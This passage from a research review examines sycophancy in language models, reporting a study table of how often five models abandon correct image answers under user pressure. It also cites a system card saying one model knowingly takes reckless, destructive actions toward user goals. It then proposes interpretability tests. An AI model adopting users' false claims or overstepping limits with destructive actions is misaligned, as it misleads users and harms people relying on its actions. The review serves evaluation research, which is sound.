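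Reasoning hasn't removed the problem in more recent models. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, tested five of them on questions about images, including clocks, medical slides and mathematical figures. They kept only questions a model first answered correctly, then had a user push a wrong answer in five ways. The table shows how often the models adopted the wrong answer.

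| Model | Bare statement, first message | Average, first message | Average, after the model had answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 78.9% | 43.4% | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.4% | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 30.8% | 17.0% | 23.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 66.8% | 59.6% | 54.5% |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 52.7% | 36.9% | 10.8% |

On average, a bare statement of the wrong answer misled models more often than claims of authority or of agreement among other people, which is odd if the models are weighing credentials. This may be because a model treats a plain statement as part of the question's facts and a stated belief as something to check. On the medical slides, the wrong answer was the opposite of the right one, so a model that became unsure had no third answer to choose.

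After giving an answer, Grok became much harder to mislead, but Claude became somewhat easier to mislead, as did the three models that Chen and colleagues tested.

Islam and colleagues also gave models back the reasoning they had written without pressure and let them answer again. On the mathematical questions, 79.2% of the answers that had followed the user became correct. The wrong answers therefore depended largely on what the models wrote under pressure. But if the restored reasoning states its conclusion, the models may have copied it, which is also a problem in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Restoring only the steps before the conclusion would test whether the models still answer correctly when they have no conclusion to copy.

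### What developers' tests could gain

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), a report on how the company tested the model, lists sycophancy among the topics of its alignment assessment. Anthropic experimented with interpretability methods in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 (2026). These included activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, and attribution graphs, which map how features influence an output.

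In its card for Claude Mythos 5 (2026), Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. The company's analyses of internal evidence indicate that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. Pandey's similar claim about sycophantic models concerns agreement with users rather than actions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. Head-level evidence could help address this problem for sycophancy. Two models might keep their correct answers equally often in a test, one because the user's opinion barely reaches the last token and the other because an error signal outweighs that opinion. The second might change its answer when the question is harder and the error signal is weaker. Patching could distinguish the models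 before that happens, and developers have the necessary access to their own models.

Turning the published experiments into a routine test would be harder. They rely on matched prompts and mostly on a one-token answer, such as the letter B. A sycophantic reply may flatter the user, leave out a criticism or soften a conclusion over several paragraphs, so no single position in it corresponds to that token. Developers would also have to find the heads in each new model and, as with planted web pages, could not tell from a shift in attention alone whether it was justified.

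A study of reasoning models could begin with multiple-choice questions, where the final answer is still one letter. Researchers could compare the reasoning with and without an appeal, find the first sentence after which the model usually chooses the persuasion target, and patch heads while the model writes that sentence. If the same heads mattered there as in direct answers, the findings from short answers would extend to reasoning. If patching had an effect only at the final letter, the heads would mainly be passing along a conclusion the model had reached by other means.
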